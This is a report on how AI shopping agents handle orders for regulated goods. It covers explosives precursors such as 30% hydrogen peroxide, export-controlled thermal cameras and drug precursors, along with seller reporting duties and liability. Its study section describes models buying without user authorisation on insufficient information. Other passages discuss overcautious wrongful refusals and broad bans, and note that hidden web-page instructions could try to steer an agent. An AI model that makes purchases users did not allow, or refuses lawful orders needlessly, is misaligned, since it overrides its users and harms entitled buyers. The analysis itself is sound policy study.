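That November, BIS suspended the rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, BIS's restrictions apply only to listed entities and to parts of them that are not legally separate, such as branches. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* warns that dealing with unlisted subsidiaries is still risky, because they are well placed to pass goods to their owners. Kharon sells screening for such subsidiaries, but the warning is reasonable. A seller that exports controlled goods should collect ownership data now, since the rule could return in five weeks.

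### When only the destination matters

Under China's newest precursor control, the delivery address can determine whether an order needs an export permit. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (22 September 2026) reported that exporters now need a permit to send any of 18 listed chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada. A separate list of 41 chemicals applies to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exports of the listed chemicals to other countries don't need these permits.

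If a university laboratory in Toronto orders one of the 18 from a Chinese supplier, the supplier must therefore obtain a permit. It doesn't need one to send the same bottle to a laboratory in Berlin for the same experiment. The buyer's identity and purpose don't affect whether the supplier must apply, though they may well affect whether the authorities approve.

The rule also covers possible salts of the listed chemicals. A salt usually has a different CAS number from the chemical it comes from, so software that searches only for the 18 CAS numbers would miss some controlled products.

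China's export control list for drug precursors began with 13 chemicals in November 2025 and gained three in May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two September additions took effect the day they were announced, so an agent provider's copy updated the evening before was already out of date.

Governments can also temporarily suspend restrictions. China normally bars most exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Wang (2026) reports in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* that China has suspended this measure until 27 January 2027. An agent should keep a suspended rule in its records, with the date when it may take effect again.

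### The thermal camera

The shop in Ohio needs to know the frame rate of the workshop's camera, meaning how many images it records per second, before shipping it. Slides from the US Department of Energy put long-wave thermal video cameras faster than 9 hertz in the more tightly controlled class, 6A003, and slower ones in 6A993. Manufacturers often sell a fast and a slow version of the same model, so the name on the product page may not be enough to determine the class.

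The slow version can go to most countries without a licence. It would probably suit the workshop, since damp in an oak table doesn't move. The agent can reasonably point this out and let the owner choose.

If the owner wants the fast version of the camera, the destination and the use matter more. In a 2009 rule, BIS removed one licence requirement for certain thermal cameras going to 36 destinations, but not for cameras that the buyer would embed in another product. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Cameras Revised* describes a later change, in which BIS dropped a licence requirement for military users in one group of countries. The shop has to check the current entry for the exact model, and to do that properly it needs to know where the camera will end up and what the workshop will do with it.

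| The agent may supply | The owner has to supply |
|---|---|
| The workshop's legal name, address and VAT number | What the camera is for |
| The exact model requested | Who will use it |
| The delivery address | Whether it will leave the country or go into another product |
| The owner's statement, unchanged | Any signature or acceptance of legal responsibility |

The agent shouldn't tell the shop that the camera is "EAR99" or "for civilian use only", even if a form offers those options. The exporter is responsible for classifying the camera, and the agent doesn't know how the owner will use it. If the owner writes "finding damp and loose veneer in customers' furniture", the shop can compare that with the workshop's trade, screen the names, classify the camera and decide whether it needs a licence.

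The owner may need to do this again later. If the camera is on the EU's list and the owner packs it in a suitcase to visit a client in Switzerland, the owner can count as an exporter under the EU regulation. A general authorisation may well cover the trip, but the owner would have to meet its conditions.

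## Deciding whether to buy, ask, hand over or refuse

Once an agent has identified an item and checked the seller and the destination, it can buy the item, ask the user or the seller a question and then continue with the order, hand over to the user to complete the purchase with the seller, or refuse.

Asking and handing over can look alike on a phone screen, but they differ in who places the order. Shopify supports both. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) says a browser agent can place an order once the buyer confirms it. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* describes handing over, where the agent prepares the purchase and the buyer controls the checkout. When the seller needs a legal declaration, handing over is safer because the buyer makes it directly to the seller.

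### The procedure

The agent should take each item separately, so that one doubtful product doesn't hold up the rest of the basket.

1. If the user has said that the goods are for hurting someone or committing some other crime, refuse.
2. Find out whether the item is regulated. If the page omits the strength or the exact model, ask the seller. A seller that can't state a chemical's strength can't know whether it has to check the buyer, so drop that product and look for one with full details.
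3. If the law bars this buyer from having the item, or bars sending it to this destination, refuse.
4. If the law requires a licence, an age check or a statement of use, buy only when the seller has already verified the buyer and that check covers the new order. Otherwise, hand over to a seller that will carry out the check.
5. If the seller needs to know the end use or end user before it can export the item, hand over.
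6. If no legal question remains, follow the user's spending limits, and ask where a mistake would be expensive.

| Item | Buyer's entitlement | Destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Not needed | Allowed | Buy |
| Status unknown | Not yet clear | Any | Ask |
| Restricted | The seller has verified it | Allowed | Buy |
| Restricted | Not yet shown | Allowed | Hand over |
| Any | Any, unless the law rules the buyer out | Depends on end use or end user | Hand over |
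| Restricted | The law rules this buyer out | Any | Refuse |
| Any | Any | Prohibited | Refuse |

Reportable precursors such as acetone count as unrestricted here.

If the agent knows that a sale would be unlawful, it shouldn't hand the purchase over to the user, because a filled basket would only help the user attempt it. It should name the rule and any lawful alternative. For example, it should tell a hobbyist in France who asks for 30% hydrogen peroxide that private customers there can't buy it above 12%, and that weaker products are available. "I can't help with that" would leave the hobbyist guessing, and a business that the agent had mistaken for a hobbyist would have no way to correct the error.

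### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose answering a question takes time the user values at 2 euros, and a mistaken purchase costs 5,000 euros. If the chance of a mistake is *p*, buying without asking costs 5,000*p* euros on average. Asking is cheaper when *p* is greater than 2/5,000, or 1 in 2,500.

This assumes that the user always notices a mistake when asked. If the user notices only half of them, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,250. The threshold is much higher for cheap goods. If the wrong hinges would cost 15 euros to replace, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds about 13%. Asking about all twelve items on the workshop's list would take 24 euros' worth of the owner's time, mostly to confirm things like sandpaper.

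Asking too many questions also makes each one less useful. Anthropic's agent Claude Duet works in the background while the user is away. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes the company's concern that frequent requests teach people to tap through them without enough thought.

The sum doesn't apply where the law forbids a sale or requires a check. Suppose the agent knows that the bleach is restricted and puts the chance that the workshop isn't a genuine business at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is 50 cents, less than the 2 euros it costs to ask, so going by the sum, the agent would skip the question. But the seller has to verify every new business customer, however trustworthy it seems. The sum also counts only the user's losses, whereas a misused precursor mostly hurts other people. A larger figure for that harm would lower the threshold for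 asking, but some orders would always fall below it, and the law doesn't let the agent skip the check for those.

An agent can still use the calculation to decide how closely to check items that show no sign of being regulated, since it cannot investigate the legal status of everything it buys.

### How far people let an agent go

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested whether AI models stop when a shopper would want them to. They began with real reviews of clothing and hotels. A clothing shopper, for example, might repeatedly complain about fit. For each shopper they wrote a base case in which everything favoured buying. The item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled the main concern, the price was normal, and the shopper could return the item.

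Most variants of the base case changed a single fact, such as "final sale" in place of "returnable within 30 days". The product and the request stayed the same. If a model bought in the base case and stopped in a variant, the changed fact was the likely reason.

Fifteen people role-played the shoppers across 270 cases. For each case they saw, they chose the most they would let an agent do alone: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. They often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even in the base cases, people did not allow automatic buying in 37 of 63 judgements.

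The fifteen came mostly from the researchers' own contacts, and two co-wrote the paper, so they can't represent shoppers in general. But much larger surveys had similar results. The paper cites one of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. InternetUA's *Anthropic готує ШІ, який зможе самостійно купувати товари замість вас* (2026) reports that the consultancy Accenture found 9% accept fully autonomous shopping and that Gartner found 11% willing to let AI make purchase decisions.

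When told to buy only if certain, the sixteen models almost always stopped if the product information was missing or contradictory. When told just to buy the best match, they stopped in only about 60% of those cases, and some of the smaller models almost never did. In 60% of the purchases made on poor information, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

The models did much better when the user stated a firm price limit. When the price was 20% above that limit, they bought in only 0.4% of cases.

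None of these goods was regulated, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often agents would make mistakes with precursors. The pattern probably does carry over, because a bleach page that omits the concentration has the same kind of gap as a shoe page that omits the width, and an agent that buys despite one gap may well buy despite the other.

The paper's proposal to learn each person's preferences works less well for regulated goods. Given 30 to 40 of a person's own judgements, a simple statistical model predicted the rest with a median accuracy of 79%. That could help an agent decide when to interrupt someone who is buying shoes, but a user who hates interruptions can't waive a seller's legal duty. Preferences also hardly transferred even between clothes and hotels for the one person tested, with accuracy falling to about 32%.

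### Rules outside the model

An agent provider can enforce a limit with ordinary code or a separate check, or it can instruct the shopping model and rely on its judgement. Shimizu and colleagues tried both.

The separate check used a second, cheaper model that was given only the product information and the shopper's concern, and could turn a purchase into a question. When applied to the recorded decisions, it stopped every purchase based on insufficient information. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 questions, compared with the 657 needed to confirm every purchase. A check that relied on the shopping model's own assessment of the evidence caught only 60% of the purchases based on insufficient information. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had deliberately made the information sufficient or insufficient, and real product pages are messier.

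Each model's instructions were a short written policy based on one person's judgements. With these instructions, the rate of purchases that the person hadn't authorised fell for all sixteen models, by an average of 35 percentage points. The best model still bought in 11% of the cases where it should have stopped, and the worst in 48%. A shopper might tolerate an 11% error rate when buying shirts, but that is far too high for purchases the law prohibits.

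Code that can block the payment should therefore enforce legal limits. Claude Duet partly does this. According to Pogorelec, its approval requests and an automated check sit outside the model that does the task, so hidden instructions on a web page can't answer them. But the check assesses whether an action matches the user's intent, so a user who really wants strong peroxide would pass it even without the legal right to buy it.

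A spending limit can also let an agent buy a regulated chemical without the customer's approval. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Walmart is introducing profiles that let customers approve each purchase by an agent or set a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. A litre of strong peroxide may cost less than $50.

Amazon Business (2025) offers companies a more relevant control. An administrator can mark a product "restricted", which shows employees a warning but doesn't by itself stop them from buying, or "blocked", which hides the product from search and prevents the purchase. An instruction in a model's prompt is like the warning because it doesn't prevent a purchase, so enforcing a legal prohibition requires a block.

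Unlike code, a model can interpret a sentence like "this is for the boat, but put it through the business". The model should therefore be free to stop a purchase that the code would allow, but never to approve one that the code has blocked.

### Ordinary goods for a harmful purpose

Suppose a user orders bolt cutters and mentions that they are for a neighbour's bicycle lock. Bolt cutters are legal to own, so no list of regulated goods would flag the order, and it would pass every check on the item, seller and destination. Only the model can catch the problem, because it reads the conversation.

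If a user says they want bolt cutters for a theft, the agent should refuse to buy them, without offering the help it would normally give after refusing on legal grounds. Suggesting another tool or handing over a basket containing the bolt cutters would also assist the theft. The agent should refuse everything else in the order that serves the same purpose, but it can still buy unrelated items, such as dog food. If the user then claims to have lost the key to their own lock, the agent shouldn't treat the earlier statement as withdrawn.

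This rule depends on what the user has said. People also write that they want to murder a stain or destroy a wasps' nest, so a model that reacted to single words would refuse many cleaners and gardeners. If a remark is unclear, the agent can ask what the user means. Dangerous buyers are so rare that an unusual combination of harmless products isn't enough reason to refuse.

### What the large companies publish

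The large companies' published rules differ most in whether they exclude products or uses. The litre of 30% peroxide is a convenient way to compare them. The last column assumes that the workshop can use every service, although most are not available to it.

| Service | Published rule | The workshop's bleach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shopping listings | No bomb precursors, corrosive substances or legally restricted goods | Excluded |
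| Google's direct checkout | No weapons, medicines or goods that need an identity check, and sellers must opt each product in | Probably excluded |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | "Eligible products" only | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Claude in Chrome | No purchases at all | The agent can't buy it |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | The user approves every payment, and illegal purchases are off limits | Possible if the sale is lawful |

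OpenAI has the longest list. Besides the goods already mentioned, it excludes pepper spray, health supplements and products designed to evade safety or compliance controls. OpenAI's guide for sellers, *Get Started*, has a shorter rule that excludes "legally restricted goods" in general and makes merchants responsible for complying.

Google lets sellers first decide whether a product should be eligible for direct checkout. Its *Prepare your Merchant Center account* describes a field that makes a product eligible, and a product is ineligible if the field is empty. This is a sensible default for regulated goods. But Google also excludes refurbished goods, engraved gifts and anything sold without a right of return, so an agent can't assume that an ineligible product is legally restricted. Sellers can attach a safety warning or legal disclaimer that buyers see at checkout, which would be a natural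 place to mention a licence requirement.

Amazon says Buy for Me, which completes purchases on other shops' websites, covers tens of millions of products. The customer confirms the address, costs and payment method before the purchase. Amazon's announcement doesn't list the excluded products. For purchases through its voice assistant, Amazon's *Recommend Products with Alexa Shopping Kit* warns that alcohol and age-restricted goods may not be available everywhere. Setting purchase rules by country follows the law more closely than a worldwide ban, but the rules take more work to maintain.

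Anthropic mostly restricts uses. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits illegally acquiring regulated substances, getting around licensing or export controls to obtain weapons, and acquiring explosive devices or their precursors. The last rule is plainly not aimed at a furniture workshop buying peroxide for oak tables, though a cautious model might read "precursors" literally and refuse. The examples in *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* include illegal or fraudulent financial transactions, but none are about regulated goods.

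Anthropic's products also differ in whether they can buy things. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars the browser agent from making purchases even if the user permits them, while Duet can buy with approval each time. A user who switches from one to the other gets a different answer about the same bottle, and the difference has nothing to do with chemicals law.

### Wrongful refusals and the case for broad bans

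A wrongful refusal delays the buyer and sometimes does more serious harm. A farmer who can't get fertiliser during the few days when the ground is fit for spreading may lose part of a crop. A laboratory may order dozens of chemicals a month, several of them on a control list, and one missing bottle can hold up an experiment. Small firms suffer most because they have no purchasing department to take over when the agent stops. These buyers also face the same refusal at every reorder because their work keeps requiring the same products.

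Even so, a provider has good reasons to ban whole categories. Under a ban, the agent refuses every such order, and a user can't change the outcome with a clever story. Without one, a provider operating in many countries would have to track every national limit for products that bring in very little revenue. Missing one dangerous order could do enormous harm. A ban also causes buyers only some inconvenience, since they can still order from the shop's website.

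The last point is true today, when agents handle a tiny share of purchases, but it will weaken if more suppliers sell mainly through agents. Bans are also broader than their purpose requires. Read literally, OpenAI's exclusion of corrosive substances covers ordinary caustic drain cleaner. And a buyer whose agent refuses may switch to an unrestricted agent on their own computer, or to a shop that asks no questions.

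The best argument against making agents refuse all orders for restricted chemicals is that handing over to the buyer gives nearly all the protection and wastes much less time. As an invented example, suppose agents receive 10,000 such orders, 9,990 of them from entitled buyers. If each refusal leaves an entitled buyer with 30 minutes of searching and form-filling, refusing wastes about 5,000 hours. If the agent instead finds the product, fills in the company details and hands over, each entitled buyer might need only five minutes, or about 830 hours across all of them. Under either policy, the agent completes none of the ten unlawful orders, and those ten buyers still face the seller's check.

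In Google's product data, a seller can already make a product ineligible for direct checkout but leave it available for "cart transfer", which presumably passes the basket to the seller's own site. Cart transfer is on by default for products Google has approved for its free listings.

A provider could also verify business users in advance. Anthropic runs a programme that lets eligible life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for farms, workshops and laboratories could let their agents prepare orders that a consumer's agent would decline. It wouldn't replace the seller's own check, but a chemistry teacher, for example, wouldn't have to prove their role to the agent for every order.

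For a general consumer assistant, a ban on completing purchases of precursors seems right for now, but a ban on finding the product and referring the buyer to a lawful seller is much harder to defend. An agent sold to businesses should not have either ban as a blanket rule.

### The twelve workshop items

The workshop's agent can now sort the whole list.

| Item | What the agent finds | Outcome |
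|---|---|---|
| Sandpaper, brushes, brass hinges, clamps, masking tape, cotton cloths, felt pads, dust masks | No restriction on the item, buyer or destination | Buy |
| Wax, wood glue | The safety data sheets show no restricted precursor | Buy |
| Wood bleach, 30% hydrogen peroxide | Restricted, and a new seller hasn't yet verified the workshop | Hand over |
| Thermal camera | Two versions under one name, shipped from the United States | Ask, then buy or hand over |

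The agent orders the first ten items at once. It then sends the owner a single message about the other two.

For the bleach, the agent has chosen a seller that carries out the full check and filled in the company's details. The owner supplies the rest and completes the order. The agent can place later orders by itself as long as the same check covers them. If the owner says the bottle is for private use on the boat, the agent should refuse in a country that bars private sales and hand the order over to the owner in one that licenses them.

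The agent asks the owner whether the slow version of the camera would do. If the owner agrees, and the shop confirms it can ship that version to the workshop without a licence or an end-use statement, the agent can place the order. If the shop wants to know who will use the camera and for what, the owner answers and completes the purchase. If the shop decides it needs an export licence, the order is put on hold until the shop has one.

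## Noticing and reporting suspicious orders

A buyer can pass every identity and licence check and still intend to misuse a chemical, so EU explosives law also requires sellers to watch for suspicious orders and report them, usually to the police. Most warning signs come from the customer's behaviour, much of which a shopping agent changes or hides.

### What sellers and marketplaces must do

Article 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) applies to anyone who supplies regulated precursors and to online marketplaces. It covers reportable precursors, such as acetone, as well as restricted ones, and attempted purchases as well as completed ones. An order is suspicious when, after considering all the relevant factors, the seller has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone means to make explosives illegally. The article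 lists five kinds of behaviour that deserve particular attention. The customer:

- seems unclear about the intended use
- seems unfamiliar with that use, or can't explain it plausibly
- wants quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use
- is unwilling to prove their identity, address or, where relevant, professional status
- insists on unusual payment methods, including large amounts of cash

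The seller may refuse a suspicious order but must report it either way, within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. The time runs from that decision, not from the order, so the seller can ask the customer a question first. The seller reports to a national contact point, which must be available day and night. For Germany, the European Commission lists the criminal police offices of all 16 states as contact points.

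The right contact point is the one in the country where the customer made or attempted the purchase. That country is obvious for a purchase in a shop, but less clear when a workshop in one country orders from a seller in another through an agent running on a server in a third.

Marketplaces must also have "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" procedures for detecting suspicious orders. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) suggest keyword searches, software that analyses a customer's purchases together, weekly or monthly reviews of past sales, and a button that sellers can use to report an order. Trained staff should review what the software finds. Under the guidelines, marketplaces don't have to monitor everything, and a marketplace with proper procedures shouldn't be liable for an order it misses.

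Part of the guidelines' section on warning signs is available only to a committee of national and industry experts, so an agent provider that built a detection system from the public list would be using an incomplete list. The guidelines encourage companies to discuss keywords with the national contact points, and a provider would need to do the same.

Suppliers in Great Britain have a similar duty. The Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* advises them, "If you're not sure, report it." In England and Wales, failing to report can lead to a fine, up to three months in prison, or both.

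### What the warning signs mean when an agent orders

An honest agent often can't say what a chemical is for, because the user only asked it to restock a list, so the seller shouldn't treat "I don't know, I'll ask" as a warning sign. Article 9 is about the customer, so the seller should judge the user's own reply. If the user doesn't reply, the seller should cancel the order, but silence alone is a poor reason to report someone, because people often ignore messages from shops.

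As in export sales, familiarity with the product is little evidence that an order is legitimate. Any shopping agent can recite the handling instructions. For a large first order, the seller could telephone the agent's user.

Unusual quantities and combinations are still visible in the order itself, but the agent may have caused them. An agent trying to save money might pick a drum because it costs less per litre than a bottle, or misread a multipack. People trying to save money can also place orders that look suspicious. Spinks, in *Counter terrorism*, a 2025 post on a training company's blog, describes how her husband ordered hydrogen peroxide to treat a houseplant for pests. He added two other chemicals to save on postage, one of them for restoring furniture. A couple of weeks later, a police officer came to the door because the types and quantities had prompted an alert.

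This is a single anecdote, and the visit ended amicably. But an agent that groups purchases to save on delivery would routinely place orders like this. It should never increase the quantity of a regulated chemical to get a discount, and it should show the user the total before ordering.

A related sign in the guidelines is that the customer refuses a weaker product that would do the job. An agent told to match a specification exactly may turn down the weaker product automatically. It should pass the seller's suggestion to the user, whose refusal would still be a warning sign.

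Sellers should take more care when judging an agent's unwillingness to prove the buyer's identity, because a well-designed agent withholds personal data until someone needs it. The law doesn't require acetone buyers to prove who they are, so an agent that declines to send a passport scan for acetone is being sensible. For a restricted precursor, the seller should explain that the law requires identification and let the agent ask the user. If the user still refuses after reading that explanation, the refusal is as suspicious as one made at a shop counter.

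A seller shouldn't trust an agent too much just because it supplies all the expected information at once. The guidelines give the example of a student who knows the university's address and VAT number and the common uses of a chemical, but probably has no authority to buy it for the university. An agent can also know these details about a company without having authority to buy for it.

Cash is irrelevant when an agent pays online, but a change of payment method could cause false alarms. The guidelines treat such a change as a possible "significant deviation" from earlier orders, which would end the one-year exemption from repeat checks. A workshop's first order through an agent may therefore trigger a new check, which seems reasonable. But if the agent uses a new substitute card number for each order, a seller that compares only card numbers would repeat the check every time. The seller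 should record which agent the customer pays through and look for changes in that arrangement.

### Who can see the whole pattern

A seller can compare an order only with orders it has already received, while a marketplace can compare orders across its sellers. An agent provider may be able to see everything a user has bought through the agent, from any shop, along with the conversations about those purchases.

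A seller may see only some of a customer's purchases. EU law already addresses this for members of the public who hold a licence, because the amounts recorded on the licence let the next seller see whether the holder may be exceeding the permitted amount or buying an odd combination. Businesses have no such shared record, so sellers can follow the guidelines' suggestion to consider several purchases together only for those a business makes within one shop or marketplace.

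The agent provider also has an incomplete view, because it doesn't see what the user buys by hand or through another agent. A provider that stores the user's history only on the user's device may see very little of that history.

An agent provider's wider view can also clear buyers of suspicion. A supplier may question an unusually large order for wood bleach from a furniture workshop. The agent provider might know that the workshop has just agreed to restore 40 tables for a hotel. With the user's permission, the agent could send the supplier that explanation, and the supplier might then have no reason to report the order.

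### Should agent providers have to report?

The law doesn't mention agent providers, and it is unclear whether any of them count as online marketplaces. There is a good case for giving them their own duty, because the law relies on sales staff to notice buyers' odd explanations and stray remarks, which now go to the agent instead.

Legislators have extended the reporting duty before. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 98/2013 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2013) applied its reporting rules to economic operators, and the 2019 law added marketplaces because so much of the trade had moved online. The Commission has been preparing a revision since 2024, which gives legislators another opportunity to extend the duty. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation, lists the aims as fixing shortcomings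 and possibly covering other high-risk chemicals. The stated aims don't mention AI agents. The 2019 law called for an evaluation by 2 February 2026, and the Commission was still working on it in November 2025.

#### Surveillance

Unlike a shop assistant, who hears a few sentences about one purchase, an agent may have read a user's email, calendar and medical questions. If the provider had to search all of that for signs of terrorism, it would be monitoring users' private matters for the police, and many honest users would reasonably stop confiding in the agent.

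EU legislators have been cautious about scanning even for material that is itself illegal. In July 2026 they renewed an interim measure that lets online services resume *voluntary* detection of child sexual abuse material, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026). The case for scanning everyone's conversations for suspicious acetone purchases is much weaker, because buying acetone is lawful.

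A narrower duty would avoid most of this. The provider would have to act only when its agent handles an order for a listed precursor, and would consider only that order and what the user said about it. The Commission's drug-precursor proposal would limit marketplaces' duty similarly.

To compare a user's orders across sellers, the provider would still have to keep a purchase history. A narrow rule would reduce the harm to privacy but not remove it. Legislators could limit the history to the date, product, strength and amount of each restricted precursor, and leave out widely used chemicals such as acetone. They could also require providers to delete it after about a year. The police would lose some information, but far fewer innocent people would have their purchases on file.

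#### Data protection

EU data-protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data and to use no more than it needs. A provider that reports users voluntarily has to justify each disclosure itself and may get it wrong. A statutory duty to report would supply the legal basis and could state which data the provider may use. The data-protection objection therefore applies more strongly to voluntary reporting than to a carefully written duty.

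The Home Office's *Consultation paper* (2021) proposed that British retailers include in their reports identifying details they already hold, such as a name or email address, without having to collect any more. The same limit would be useful for agent providers because it would stop them from questioning users just to fill in a report.

#### False alarms

Since very few buyers intend harm, most flags will be wrong even if the detection system is good. The wide range of products that contain explosives precursors makes this worse. The European Commission's *Impact assessment* (2018) lists printer ink cartridges, shampoos, carpet cleaners and nail polish removers among the products that contain them in low concentrations. The exemption for weak, complex mixtures covers only some of these products.

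Limiting the duty to listed precursors helps here too. Suppose a provider handles 50 million orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1% of whatever it examines. If it examines every order, staff have to review 500,000 false flags. At 15 minutes each, that takes 125,000 hours, or about 78 full-time reviewers. If one order in 1,000 contains a listed precursor and the software examines only those, it produces 500 false flags, which take 125 hours. (These figures are invented, but the reduction would be large under most assumptions.)

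The number of false alarms among reports made under the existing duty is hard to find. Member states must send the Commission the number of suspicious transactions every year, separating online from offline reports, but the Commission's page about the law gives no totals. In the Home Office's *Poisons* (2017), a written parliamentary answer, the minister declined to give British figures because of "operational security".

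Banking gives a rough idea of how much sorting an authority has to do once reporting becomes routine. Germany's financial intelligence unit, the FIU, received 265,708 reports in one year and passed on 87,731 analyses, about one for every three reports. This doesn't mean that a third of the reports were justified, because an analysis may combine several reports and passing it on proves nothing about the customer.

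Penalties could easily make over-reporting worse. If a provider risks prosecution for missing a dangerous order but nothing for reporting an innocent one, it will report almost anything. Legislators should give agent providers the same protection that the guidelines describe for marketplaces, so that a provider with reasonable procedures isn't liable for every order it misses. Authorities could also publish how many reports they receive nationally each year and how many lead to an investigation, since these totals probably wouldn't help a terrorist.

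#### Agents that users run themselves

A user who wants to avoid the reporting duty can run an agent on their own computer, where no provider sees the orders. People with something to hide have the most reason to do this, so the duty would probably lead to the discovery of fewer dangerous buyers than its supporters hope.

The seller's duty would still apply whichever agent placed the order. Most people won't change software over a rule that affects a handful of products, and people planning a crime don't always take precautions. The agent's duty could be worthwhile even if it caught only some of them, provided it caused everyone else little trouble. A broad duty wouldn't meet that condition, because it would give many ordinary users a good reason to leave too.

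On balance, it seems justified to give agent providers a narrow duty to report suspicious orders, but not to make them search users' conversations. Until legislators decide, a provider can set up a team of trained reviewers, agree a procedure with the national contact points, and report the rare order in which a user has plainly said they intend to hurt people.

### What to put in a report

Under Article 9, a report must give the customer's identity if possible and all the details that made the order suspicious. The guidelines suggest including the name, transaction number, time, products and amounts. For sales in a shop, they also mention the customer's appearance, vehicle and any security camera footage. An agent's order has none of these, but other details can take their place.

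| Detail | Why the police need it |
|---|---|
| That an agent placed the order, and which one | Explains odd timing or wording |
| Who chose the product and amount, the user or the agent | A bulk discount may explain a large order |
| The seller's questions and the user's answers, word for word | Shows what the customer personally said |
| The reason for suspicion, and anything that points the other way | Lets an officer judge how urgent the report is |
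| Whether the goods have left the warehouse | There may still be time to stop the delivery |

The report should include only the parts of the conversation that concern the order, and it should keep facts separate from the model's interpretation of them. "The user asked for 20 litres and didn't answer a question about the use" is more helpful than a risk score of 0.87, which an officer can't check.

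A model can draft the report, but a trained person should decide whether to send it. The reviewer can make that decision before the 24-hour reporting period begins, as long as the company doesn't use the review as an excuse to leave worrying orders in a queue.

### What the agent should tell the user

Before a user buys a regulated chemical for the first time, the agent should explain that sellers must report suspicious orders. If the provider reports orders too, the agent should say so. This explanation takes a few seconds to read and may deter dishonest buyers.

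It is harder to decide whether to tell a user about a particular report. Telling them would let an innocent person correct a mistake quickly, but it could also warn a dangerous person before the police act. The explosives law has no rule on this. The guidelines recommend that authorities protect whoever made the report. Britain's National Crime Agency promises not to tell the subject of a drug precursor report who made it.

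The agent should therefore neither announce a report nor deny one. If a user asks, it can reply that it can't discuss whether anyone has reported an order. It should give every user who asks the same reply, so that the reply doesn't reveal whether a report exists. The provider can make this easier by keeping its reports where the shopping model can't read them, so that the agent has nothing to hide or lie about. The agent can still tell the user that the order hasn't gone through and which information the seller needs.

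### Correcting a mistaken flag

Mistakes are easiest to correct before anyone sends a report. If a customer hasn't stated the intended use or has ordered a strange quantity, the seller or provider can usually ask about it, and an ordinary answer often resolves the concern. Under the guidelines, warning signs must not have discriminatory effects, so reviewers should also check whether the software flags customers with foreign names or from certain districts more often than others with similar orders.

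Mistakes are harder to correct after a seller has reported a customer. Article 9 gives the customer no right to appeal against the report, although the law gives that right to people who are refused a licence. Data-protection law generally lets people see and correct the data a company holds about them, but exceptions can apply during a police investigation. A seller or provider that discovers a mistake should send a correction, with the original reference number, to the contact point that received the report, without waiting for the customer to ask.

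Companies should also delete their own flags once they have cleared a customer, so that a farmer whose fertiliser order looked odd in March doesn't face extra questions every spring. They shouldn't share flags with other sellers either, since one shop's mistake could then stop the farmer from buying anywhere.

### A drum of bleach and a missing bottle

Six months after its first purchase, the workshop's agent reorders the wood bleach and chooses a 25-litre drum because it costs less per litre. The workshop has only ever bought one litre at a time, so the seller stops the order and asks why the workshop needs so much. The agent passes the question to the owner, who replies that the workshop wants one litre as usual. The seller changes the order. Because the seller has no reasonable grounds for suspicion, it has nothing to report.

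As a professional user, the workshop must also report a significant disappearance or theft of a regulated precursor within 24 hours of detecting it. Under the guidelines, anyone who is unsure whether a loss is significant should ask the contact point. An agent that tracks supplies may be the first to notice that a bottle is missing. If it treats this as low stock and orders a replacement, the owner may never find out, so it should ask the owner where the bottle went before buying another.

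## Who is responsible when a restricted sale goes wrong

The seller's duties stay the same when the buyer uses an AI agent. Article 8 of the EU's explosives law makes no exception for automated orders, so a seller that ships 30% hydrogen peroxide without the required check breaks the law whether a workshop's owner or the owner's agent placed the order.

A contract that an agent makes within its instructions generally binds the user. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets an "electronic agent" form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. Under the act's official commentary, the software is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. People can undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a site that gives them no chance to correct it.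 That rule doesn't apply when a user's own agent misreads a multipack, because the agent made the mistake.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting that leads to much the same result. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it to carry them out. But the seller couldn't hold the workshop to its agent's order for 5,000 litres of bleach if the owner had no reason to expect the order and the seller should have recognised it as a mistake. A model law binds nobody until a country adopts it, so for now the workshop's contracts depend on national law.

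None of this makes an unlawful sale lawful, because a binding agreement to buy the bleach doesn't entitle the user to have it.

### Four kinds of liability

One bad sale can lead to several separate legal disputes.

| Kind of law | What has to be decided | Example with the bleach |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Who agreed to what, and who bears the loss | The owner wants a refund for a bottle of the wrong strength |
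| Regulatory | Whether a business with a legal duty performed it | An inspector finds that the seller verified nobody |
| Criminal | Whether someone committed an offence, usually knowingly | A buyer lied about the use in order to make explosives |
| Product liability | Whether a defective product caused injury or damage | A hobbyist suffers burns from bleach that the agent described as weak |

An agent provider's terms might make the user responsible for every purchase, which could determine who pays for an unwanted one. But those terms can't remove the seller's statutory duty, and they don't bind an injured bystander who never agreed to them.

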